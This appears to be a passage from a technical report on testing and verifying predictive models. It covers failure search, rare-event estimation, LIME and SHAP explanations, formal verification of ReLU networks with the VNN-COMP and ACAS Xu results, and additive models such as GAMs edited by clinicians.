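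*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that differences between seeds also increase the evidence needed to conclude that one medical-imaging model is better than another.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports more reassuring results. Similarly accurate models of reoffending can agree about individual inmates far more often than the theoretical worst case suggests. Where the models disagree about an inmate, the paper proposes using the lowest of their risk estimates. But the study used interpretable models and measured agreement on people in the dataset, so opaque models could still disagree widely about someone unlike those people.

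### Searching for failures

A developer can also look for failures instead of relying on random tests to find them. D'Amour and colleagues describe stress tests that do this. Some compare accuracy between groups of cases, some use altered or newly collected data, and others change one detail of a case to check whether the output responds as it should.

Weak-segment search automates the choice of which groups to compare, for example by fitting a small decision tree to the model's errors and reporting the leaves where errors are most common. One leaf might be patients over 80 with low blood sodium. Some segments will look weak by chance, since among 1,000 equally sound segments about 50 will fail a test at the 5% level. The developer therefore has to check each finding on fresh cases. The method also needs cases with known outcomes, so it cannot find a weak segment where there are no such cases.

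Tests that alter a case can cover inputs outside the data, because they do not always require a known outcome. If a developer raises a past borrower's debt ratio from 60 to 70, model B's predicted chance of default falls from 50% to 26.9%. The developer can see that this is probably wrong without data on any borrower with a ratio of 70. An optimisation program can generate thousands of such counterexamples by searching for the change that most severely violates an expected rule. Some will be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and someone has to remove them.

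A search that finds no failures is only limited evidence that a model has none, since another method might have found some. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model and ran about a dozen stress tests on them. A version's performance on one test was usually a poor guide to its performance on another.

Some search methods can also estimate how often a model fails. At a failure rate near one in a billion, random sampling may need billions of runs, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out. Importance sampling instead draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, then gives each failure the weight

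p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the input's real frequency. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of draws, is the estimated failure rate. Suppose one real input in a million causes a failure, but one in ten does under q. If all failures have the same weight, it is 10⁻⁵. Then 10,000 draws contain about 1,000 failures, and 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ / 10,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this approach on three small language models. As a stand-in for a failure, they used the model choosing a particular rare word or word fragment as its next output. They ran more than four billion random inputs to find the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling was generally more accurate than fitting a probability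 distribution to the model's internal signals and extrapolating into its tail, and both were better than random sampling.

Importance sampling fails if the search misses the inputs that cause most failures. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the estimate can then become very unstable or collapse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, searches over inputs often find no examples and return an estimate of zero. This error is especially dangerous because it makes the model look perfectly safe.

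The same paper develops an alternative that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one input in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for nine levels, the final probability is one in a billion. Each step needs only a modest sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) keeps importance sampling but mixes in draws from the original distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much a single failure can distort the estimate, but it does not find failures the search missed.

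These methods are harder to apply to patients or borrowers. Wu and Hilton could specify how often each input occurred because they had defined the distribution. A bank has no such description of applicants who differ from its past borrowers. It can assume a distribution, but the estimated failure rate will depend on that assumption.

### Explanations made after training

An analyst can also try to find out what a finished model has learned. In the most common methods, the analyst changes the inputs, records the outputs and summarises the pattern, none of which requires access to the model's weights.

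Partial dependence shows the average effect of one feature. The analyst gives every case in a dataset the same value v for that feature, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other features of case i)

The team could have tested the pneumonia networks by marking every patient as asthmatic and averaging the predicted risks, then doing the same with every patient marked as non-asthmatic. If the first average had been lower, the team would have observed the asthma rule in the networks rather than only inferring it.

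The average can hide opposite effects in different groups. Suppose a drug raises the logit by 1 for patients with kidney disease and lowers it by 1 for everyone else. If the two groups are the same size, the average logit does not change. An analyst can look for such effects by plotting pairs of features, but the 46 pneumonia features form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, and a fault may depend on four features at once.

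LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a single prediction. It creates many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs. Copies that are closer to the original count for more. If f is the opaque model, g the simple one and w(z) the weight of copy z, LIME looks for a simple g with a small value of

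Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Suppose model B's logit rises by 0.1 for each point of debt ratio up to 60 and falls by 0.1 for each point above 60. For an applicant with a ratio of 30, LIME might use copies with ratios between 20 and 40. It would report that risk rises with debt, which is true in that range but does not reveal the fault above 60. For an applicant at exactly 60, with copies spread evenly on both sides, the best-fitting straight line is flat. LIME would then report that the debt ratio has no effect, although a change of ten points in either direction lowers the logit by 1.

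SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, uses a method from game theory to divide a prediction among its features. It starts with the features of a comparison case and replaces them one at a time with the applicant's. A feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature is replaced, taken over all possible orders and usually over many comparison cases. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction for the comparison cases.

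In one common version, some of these mixtures lie outside the tested region. The unit from the earlier example computes max(0, debt ratio + card use − 100) and has a weight of −0.1. It is zero for both the applicant, who has a debt ratio of 55 and card use of 40, and the comparison borrower, who has 5 and 90. If the debt ratio changes to the applicant's value first, the mixture has a debt ratio of 55 and card use of 90, and the unit lowers the logit by 4.5. Changing card use to 40 then returns the unit to zero. In the other order, the unit stays at zero throughout. Averaging over both orders gives the debt ratio a share of −2.25 and card use a share of +2.25.

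This explanation of the applicant's score is misleading, because the unit contributed nothing to the score. It is still useful as a warning, because an analyst who sees that a high debt ratio seems to lower the risk may then find the fault. Versions of SHAP that use only realistic mixtures would give a more sensible explanation but miss the fault.

Rudin, who prefers to use readable models from the start, argues that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. An analyst can run both on any particular input to see whether they agree, but can't check every input. Even complete agreement would not show how the model works. In the recidivism data that Rudin describes, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation could attribute a prediction to race when the model used only age and criminal history. She suggests calling such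 explanations "summaries of predictions". She also criticizes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network, for leaving out what the network did with those parts.

Defenders of after-the-fact explanations can accept most of this and still reply that an incomplete explanation can reveal a fault. Rudin herself writes that an explanation would have exposed the hospital X-ray networks' use of the word "portable" in the images. She also accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, where a readable model is hardest to build. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop proposed counting a model as unsafe if it gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. Held-out tests are poorly suited to finding such a model, because its answers are correct.

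Explanations can also help to detect underspecification. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, describes earlier research that compared the explanations of several models from the same training procedure. If equally accurate models rely on different features, the data have not determined which features a model should use. This comparison might have shown that some of the kidney networks relied on the time of day more than others. But if every pneumonia network's explanation had listed asthma as protective, the comparison would not have revealed the problem, and the team would still have needed a doctor who knew why the asthmatics survived.

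## Proving what a model does on every input in a region

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a stated property on every input in a stated set. It does not need past cases with known outcomes. For example, a bank might want the predicted chance of default to be at least 50% (the property) for every debt ratio from 60 to 100 (the input set). A program called a verifier searches the set for an input that breaks the property and returns either that input, called a counterexample, or a proof that none exists. For model B from the debt-ratio example, it might return a ratio of 100, where the predicted chance is 1.8%. If the verifier runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

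A verifier works on the model's weights, so complexity does not rule out a proof in principle, but if the weights are secret, only the owner can attempt one. If the user states the property in terms of the logit (here, that it is at least 0), the verifier has only linear pieces to analyse in a ReLU network.

### A network with two units

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units:

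f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The property is that the output never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit receives a value between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. An output of 1 would require the first unit to give 1, which happens only at x = 1, while the second gives 0, which happens only up to x = 0.5.

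The verifier can do better by splitting the input range at 0.5, where the second unit switches on.

| Part of the range | First unit | Second unit | f(x) | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | x | x − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The exact range over the whole input set is 0 to 0.5, so the property holds. If the property had been that the output never exceeds 0.4, the verifier could have returned x = 0.45 as a counterexample, and anyone could confirm it by running the network.

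Splitting alone isn't enough, because interval arithmetic would still give a range of 0 to 1 in the right half. The range narrows because once each unit is fixed on or off, the network is a linear formula in which the two x's cancel.

### Avoiding most of the cases

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so n units have 2ⁿ combinations. Within each combination the network is linear, so a computer can quickly find the highest output by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

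Usually, most combinations never occur. In the small network, the first unit is on throughout the range, so only two of the four combinations can occur. In a network with one input and one hidden layer of n units, each unit switches at most once along the range, so the range splits into at most n + 1 pieces. The number of pieces grows much faster with more inputs and layers.

A verifier that uses branch and bound first computes a quick, possibly loose limit on the output over the whole input set. If that limit proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by cutting the range of a feature or by assuming that one unit is on in one half and off in the other. It then computes a new limit for each half, discards any half where the new limit proves the property, and splits the rest again. Most verifiers also search for a counterexample before they start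 the proof.

The verifier needs fewer splits when the limits are tighter. Bound propagation gets tighter limits than interval arithmetic by enclosing each unit's output between two straight lines and carrying those lines through the network as functions of x. In the example, ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least x − 0.5, so f(x) is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) is also at most x/2, so f(x) is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0. This gives the exact range, 0 to 0.5, without splitting.

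Some lines give tighter limits than others. A flat line at zero is also a valid lower limit for the second unit, but using it proves only that f(x) is at most 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such lines automatically to tighten the limits (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In a large network, some slack remains at every unit that could be either on or off, and it builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier still has to split.

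Integer programming describes the same problem as a list of inequalities. Suppose a unit receives z, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and outputs y. A variable d is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The inequalities

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

force y to equal z when d is 1 and to equal 0 when d is 0. A general-purpose solver begins by letting d take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program and gives a limit on the output. It then fixes the d of one unit after another at 0 or 1. This works best on smaller networks, and α,β-CROWN uses it there.

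*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) also puts off splitting for as long as possible, but in a different way. Its algorithm extends the simplex method for linear programs. It gives each unit separate variables for its input and output, and at first does not enforce the relation between them. To look for an output of at least 0.6 in the small network, it might start with x = 0.8 and set the second unit's output to 0. That unit should output 0.3, so the algorithm corrects the value, and the total drops to 0.5. The algorithm keeps making such repairs and splits on a unit only when they do not settle the question. In the paper's experiments, it could ignore many units altogether.

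### How hard the problem can get

Katz and colleagues report that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Finding a counterexample, an input that violates the property, is therefore as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking a counterexample only requires running the network on it. Deciding whether the property holds on every input in the region is then co-NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

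The same holds for monotonicity, the requirement that a prediction never falls (or never rises) when a chosen feature increases and the others stay fixed. A verifier can check it by comparing two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in that feature. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking the monotonicity of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, as is interval verification, which checks whether the outputs stay within stated limits. He notes that earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already established this result, but his construction is more explicit.

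The construction starts from a logical formula, for which one wants to know whether any choice of true and false values satisfies it. Wurm turns the formula into a ReLU network g with outputs between 0 and 1. If no choice satisfies the formula, g is zero for every input. If some choice does, g reaches 1. He then adds a feature t, between 0 and 1, and defines

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t)

If g is zero everywhere, so is M, and it never falls. But if g(z) equals a positive number c for some z, then M falls from c to 0 at that z as t rises from 0 to c. M is therefore monotone exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast monotonicity check for all ReLU networks would also be a fast way to determine whether any such formula has a solution.

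Networks with sigmoid units are even harder to verify. For a ReLU network, specifying which units are on reduces the problem to a linear program. This doesn't work for sigmoid units because their curves have no linear pieces. According to Wurm, checking monotonicity in sigmoid networks is at least as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, which is probably harder than any problem in NP or co-NP. He thinks this is why existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise-linear networks or sometimes give no answer.

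These results concern the worst case over all networks. Wurm's network encodes a logic puzzle, and a network trained on loan records need not resemble it. Still, the results imply that any verifier that always reaches an answer will take impractically long on some networks, unless all NP problems can be solved efficiently. Success on one network therefore does not guarantee success on the next. The hard cases do not depend on finely tuned weights, either. Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that small random changes to every weight do not, in general, make verification fast on average.

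Small networks are still easy to check. If the eight hidden units of the 1997 pneumonia network had been ReLU units, there would have been at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations of active and inactive units, which a present-day computer could probably check in seconds. Yes-or-no features complicate the check because a linear program lets them take any value from 0 to 1. A proof over this larger set still covers every real patient, but a counterexample might be an impossible patient, such as one with a value of 0.5 for asthma. To exclude such cases, the solver also needs an on-off variable for each yes-or-no feature.

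A developer can also avoid the search by choosing a model that is monotone by construction.

### Tree ensembles and overlapping leaves

A single decision tree is easy to verify, because the verifier only has to list the leaves that inputs in the set can reach and find their lowest and highest values. An ensemble is harder because its output combines one leaf from every tree, and a combination can occur only if at least one input falls into all of its leaves.

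Suppose two trees each add to a borrower's logit. The first adds 1 if the debt ratio is above 40 and 0 otherwise. The second adds 1 if the ratio is below 30 and 0 otherwise. Adding the highest leaf of each tree gives an upper bound of 2, but the true maximum is 1 because no debt ratio is both above 40 and below 30. Interval arithmetic gave a loose bound for the two ReLU units for the same reason.

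If each of 100 trees has eight leaves, there are 8¹⁰⁰ ways to pick one leaf per tree, which equals the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of 300 ReLU units. Here too, branch and bound can discard most of them. The verifier adds one tree at a time and drops a combination once its leaves no longer overlap, or once no choice of leaves from the remaining trees could break the property. Because leaves are boxes, a set of leaves shares a common input whenever every two of them overlap, so the verifier only needs to check pairs, which it can do in advance. The 
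method works less well on many deep trees that split on many different features, because they leave far more compatible combinations than a few shallow trees do.

For the boosted model with six warning signs, a verifier would quickly find the applicant who has all six. In the same way, it would find the near-certain prediction of repayment that six mildly protective features produce.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

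In the best-known application, Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 neural networks built as an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder. It returns five scores, and the lowest determines whether the aircraft keeps its course or turns. Each network had 300 ReLU units, making it far larger than any that dedicated verifiers had handled before, which typically had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

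Katz and colleagues proved that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not alter the advice.

The competition organisers still use these networks as a benchmark. The benchmark has ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, giving 186 cases. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per case, three verifiers solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Many of the proofs took α,β-CROWN about two seconds.

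ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to verification. It has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, and engineers know what the advice should be over large parts of the input space. But each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, while whether two aircraft collide depends on a whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in response. CORA, another tool in the competition, can also analyse a network together with the system it controls, but this requires a model of that system as well.

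### What current verifiers can handle

In the main part of the 2026 competition, 13 tools worked on 3,373 cases from 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the previous year. The 94% success rate does not carry over directly to other networks, because some teams that proposed benchmarks removed cases that simple methods could solve, and every benchmark had to fit into a limited total running time.

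The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier with 30 inputs | about 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of units that can switch within the input set matters more, as do the kinds of operation in the network. The VGG-16 cases involved limited changes to the pixels of a given image, in some cases to a single pixel, and such changes probably leave most units in the same state. The vision transformers contain operations that are not piecewise linear, and their benchmark leaves out the easy cases.

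The tools also handled sigmoid units in practice, despite the theoretical difficulty. In one benchmark of networks that combined ReLU and sigmoid units and had at least 342,000 weights, six tools solved all 72 cases.

The sentence classifier is the most relevant benchmark for banks and hospitals, because its 30 numeric inputs and single hidden layer of 128 units make it comparable in size to a network for a table of borrowers or patients. The result suggests that proofs are feasible for networks of this size, at least when the input sets are about as large as those in the benchmark. Those sets were boxes around variants of a known sentence. A box that covers every possible applicant would let many more units switch, making a proof harder.

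One team also tested α,β-CROWN on a broader sample of 60,000 questions about whether small changes to a test image could alter a classification, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The verifier left 5% unanswered overall and 14% for one of the six networks. The developers had trained all six specifically to make such proofs possible.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. The organisers recorded at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. The tool with the most had 955 such results, many of them caused by a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark designed to contain hard-to-find counterexamples.

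Running the network exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample or somebody already knows the answer. On the vision transformer benchmark, the organisers credited a tool called ACT with proofs in all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but some of its proofs on other benchmarks were false. False proofs would be hard to detect on this one because the team that proposed it had removed most cases with counterexamples.

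Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the model rounds every result. A proof with almost no margin may therefore not hold for the model in use. Ladner and colleagues say that, as a long-term goal, verifiers should output proofs that other programs can check. Such proofs would also make it easier to trust tools like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck solved 3,108 cases with no recorded errors.

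### Somebody has to write the property

Most of the competition's properties concern robustness, meaning that the output must not change when the input changes slightly. Such properties are popular because writing them requires little knowledge of the task. The user takes an input with a known answer and requires the same answer for every input in a small box around it. In one benchmark, the tools had to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 cases, but a robot's camera usually moves farther than that.

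Small boxes around known cases leave out any applicant unlike all past borrowers. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop similarly criticized robustness research on images for mostly considering small changes to pixel values, whereas real disturbances come from rain, fog or objects that people have altered. They also pointed out that verification often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical formula.

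A partial solution is to place a second network in front of the first. The second network generates images with a realistic kind of distortion, controlled by a few numbers. The verifier analyses both networks together over a range of those numbers, so the proof covers only the distortions that the second network can produce.

Verifying a larger region requires knowing what the output should be there. An engineer can say that a distant intruder poses no threat, but a bank doesn't know the right default risk for a combination of features it has never seen. It can usually say only which direction of change is plausible, for instance that more debt should not lower the predicted risk. A verifier can check this well outside the tested region, and it would find the hidden unit from the earlier example that lowers the predicted risk for applicants who combine high debt with high card use.

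The pneumonia team could likewise have checked whether asthma ever lowers the predicted risk, but only because they already suspected it. To find patterns that nobody suspected, they would have had to check all 46 features this way and show the results to clinicians. An unconstrained network would probably fail this check for most features somewhere in its input space. In the 2026 competition, four tools found counterexamples in all 50 cases of a benchmark on monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks. The organisers have not yet published a description of the cases, so it is unclear how serious the failures are.

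It would be more informative to ask how far each feature can lower the risk, starting with the largest drops. The user can exclude some impossible cases from the search with linear rules, such as requiring years of employment to be at most age minus 14, but many medical impossibilities are harder to write as a formula.

A property can also be too strict. If a lender requires that an applicant's postcode have no effect on the score, Wurm's analysis suggests almost any trained network will fail, typically by a margin too small to matter. The lender would have to decide how much influence is acceptable, which is not a mathematical question. It faces a similar choice if it instead requires that the model never differ from a trusted reference model by more than a stated amount.

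## Scorecards and additive models, whose worst case can be computed

A verifier has to search for the worst case of a neural network or tree ensemble because the features interact inside the model. Some simpler models treat each feature separately, so a person can calculate their highest and lowest possible predictions by hand.

The most familiar additive model is logistic regression, which gives each feature one fixed weight. A scorecard is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, called points, and whose features are usually yes-or-no questions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Anyone aged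 40 or over loses a point.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Each point adds 1 to the logit. Scores range from −1 to 4, so every prediction lies between 11.9% and 95.3%, whatever the clerk enters. Entering 60 prior arrests instead of 6 doesn't change the score, but entering 0 lowers it by at least two points. The prisoner's lawyer could find that error by redoing the sum.

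Experts have written scorecards by hand since at least 1928, and doctors use hundreds of them. Rudin's example came from a learning algorithm called RiskSLIM. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to produce an inaccurate scorecard, so algorithms of this kind search directly for the model f that minimises an expression such as

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × size(f)

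where size is the number of terms. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm keeps a term only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. This search is computationally hard in the worst case, as verification is. But the developer does it once, during training, and anyone can then check the result in a minute.

Converting numbers into yes-or-no questions loses detail. In the 1990s pneumonia project, medical experts divided age into ten ranges by hand. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model on the experts' ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

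A generalized additive model, or GAM, keeps the numbers and replaces each weight with a curve:

logit(p) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a shape function, which gives one feature's contribution to the score. The function can be curved, so a GAM can treat both very low and very high body temperatures as dangerous without anyone choosing the ranges. Caruana and colleagues shift each function so that its average over the training patients is zero, which means that a value above zero indicates more risk than average.

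A GA2M is a GAM that also has terms for some pairs of features:

logit(p) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

People can inspect a pair term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis. The training program first fits the single-feature curves, then ranks all pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors and keeps the best few. In the pneumonia data it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, including one that linked age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, this term added the most risk for the youngest, while the risk it added for patients without cancer rose with age.

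The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is an open-source method for fitting additive models. It builds each curve from many small decision trees, so each curve consists of a finite number of flat steps.

### Finding the extremes one feature at a time

Suppose a bank's additive model predicts default from three features, with one curve for each. The bank finds the lowest and highest points of each curve, then adds the lowest points together and the highest points together.

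| Term | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept (b₀) | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Debt ratio | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Years in current job | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Missed payments | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| Total logit | −4.8 | 1.3 |
| Predicted chance of default | 0.8% | 78.6% |

Every prediction this model can make lies between 0.8% and 78.6%. The calculation works because each feature appears in only one term. Setting the debt ratio to its worst value does not stop the other features from taking their worst values too, so

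max Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) = Σ max fⱼ(xⱼ)

If 20 curves have 100 steps each, they allow 10⁴⁰ combinations, but the bank needs to read only 2,000 numbers to find the limits. The limits cover even applicants unlike any past borrower. If some combinations are impossible, the true range may be narrower, but the limits still hold.

An additive model without pair terms also has no hidden behaviour that appears only for untested combinations of ordinary values. The network in the earlier example had a unit that was zero for every past borrower and affected only applicants with both high debt and high card use. An additive model has no term that could do this. Its score for an applicant with a debt ratio of 55 and card use of 95 is the sum of two curves, and the bank has data on each value separately. The model will still underestimate the risk if the two problems together are much more dangerous than either suggests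 alone.

Pair terms bring back some of the risk of unexpected outputs on untested inputs. A heat map of debt ratio and card use has a corner with no borrowers, and the training program fills it with values that no data support. A developer can at least see that the corner is empty if the software marks where the data are.

Pair terms also make the worst case harder to compute. Suppose two yes-or-no features each add 1 to the logit, and their pair term adds 0.5 if exactly one is present and subtracts 1 if both are. One feature alone gives 1.5 and both give 1, so the maximum is 1.5. Adding up each term's separate maximum gives a safe upper limit, which here is 2.5. To find the exact maximum, a program has to consider linked features together. This is quick if the pairs form simple chains, but it can become as hard as verifying a network if many pairs overlap.

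A readable model can still have an unbounded logit if it includes a linear term without a cap. Suppose the bank adds a term that lowers the logit by 0.02 for every thousand dollars of income. An income of $50,000 lowers it by 1. If a clerk types 50000 into a field meant for thousands, the term lowers the logit by 1,000, and the predicted chance of default is practically zero. A staircase curve cannot fail this way because it stays level beyond its last step.

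Anyone who reads the bank's formula can foresee the problem with income before the model scores its first applicant. That is the main advantage of a readable form, but it does not make the output correct. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model made of simple rules, warns that the rules may reflect bias or measurement error, and that nobody should use them as diagnostic thresholds before experts have checked them.

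### Curves from the pneumonia records

Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM and a GA2M to the records of the 14,199 pneumonia patients, with the same training and test patients as in the 1990s. They also predicted which patients at another hospital would return within 30 days of going home, using 195,901 training patients and 3,956 features. The table gives the AUC on held-out patients.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
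|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M did about as well as the best opaque model on both tasks. Only about 470 of the pneumonia test patients died, so the smaller differences in that column may be due to chance. The table leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, whose lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put them level with the GA2M or slightly ahead.

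The GA2M also learned the asthma pattern, and anyone looking at its graphs could see it. As with the weight in logistic regression, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term does not bias the predictions as a whole, because each term averages zero over the training patients. The researchers did not test a repaired model.

Deleting a term from a finished model leaves the other curves unchanged. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without the feature changes them, because features are correlated. Wheezing, for example, might take over part of the effect of asthma. Even without retraining, related terms may already include some of that effect, so an expert who repairs the asthma term should check those too.

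The age curve was flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, rose slowly until 66 and then climbed quickly to about +0.35 at 86. The whole rise multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9. It included sudden jumps at 67 and 86, and the risk seemed to drop above age 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 could reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The jump at 86 could mean that doctors treat very old patients differently, or it could be an artefact. They attribute the drop after 100 to overfitting, since very few patients were that old. They assume that boosted trees learn similar jumps, which go unnoticed because nobody can see the curve.

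The heart-rate curve was high below 30 and above 125 but showed no detail between 40 and 120. This odd shape led the researchers to discover that the database recorded a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients. AUC would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients came from the same database. A developer who noticed it could easily fix the model by treating every pulse between 40 and 120 the same way as a recorded zero.

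### Editing a curve by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* presents GAM Changer, an editing tool that lets doctors make such repairs without writing code. A physician on the research team used it on a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children, and the model had an AUC of 0.865 on held-out cases.

In the curve for body temperature, risk peaked near 96°F, although there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The risk also dipped slightly between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before they treated for sepsis. The physician flattened this dip so that the model would not underestimate the risk to feverish children. The curve wavered between 104°F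 and 105.5°F, and the program replaced that section with the closest curve that never falls. The physician worried that a child could die because his temperature fell in one of the dips and the model raised no alarm.

GAM Changer recalculates the model's performance after each edit, for all patients or for a chosen group. It also shows which other features are unusual among the affected patients. For instance, an edit for the very old will affect more women than men. Users can undo any edit and must confirm each one before saving the model.

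These safeguards can catch a clumsy edit, but they can't show that an edit is right. The program measures performance on records from the same source as the training data, and those records contain the treatment effects that the physician wants to remove from the model. Correcting the asthma term would therefore probably lower the measured accuracy. The expert has to judge whether the edit is right, and can record the reasons in the history that the program keeps.

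### The largest disagreement with a trusted model

With many features, the limits of an additive model can be too wide to be useful. If 46 curves each range from −0.2 to 0.3 and the intercept is −2.2, the logit ranges from −11.4 to 11.6, or practically from 0% to 100%. It is then more informative to ask where the model differs most from one that people already trust. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this the maximum deviation and define it as

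max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

Here f is the new model, f₀ is the reference model, and D measures the gap between their outputs, such as the difference between two predicted probabilities. The certification set C contains every input the model might receive, however improbable. It includes inputs with a body temperature of 27°C, for example, because a severely hypothermic patient can be that cold.

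The reference model could be an established credit score, a decision tree that engineers have approved, or an earlier version that has been in use for years. The certification set can be the whole input space or boxes of a chosen size around known cases. The boxes leave out more of the unrealistic combinations of inputs.

If both models are decision trees, a program compares every pair of overlapping leaves. Two trees with eight leaves each have at most 64 pairs, so finding the exact answer takes almost no time.

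If the new model is additive and the reference is a tree, the program checks each leaf of the tree. The reference's prediction is constant within a leaf, so the program only has to find the new model's highest and lowest outputs there, which it can do one feature at a time. Suppose the bank's reference tree predicts a 5% chance of default for debt ratios up to 40 and 30% for higher ones. In the earlier additive model, the debt curve ranges from −1.0 to 0.5 in the lower group and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the higher one.

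| Debt ratio | Reference tree | Range of the additive model | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 5% | 0.8% to 57.4% | 52.4 points |
| Above 40 | 30% | 3.6% to 78.6% | 48.6 points |

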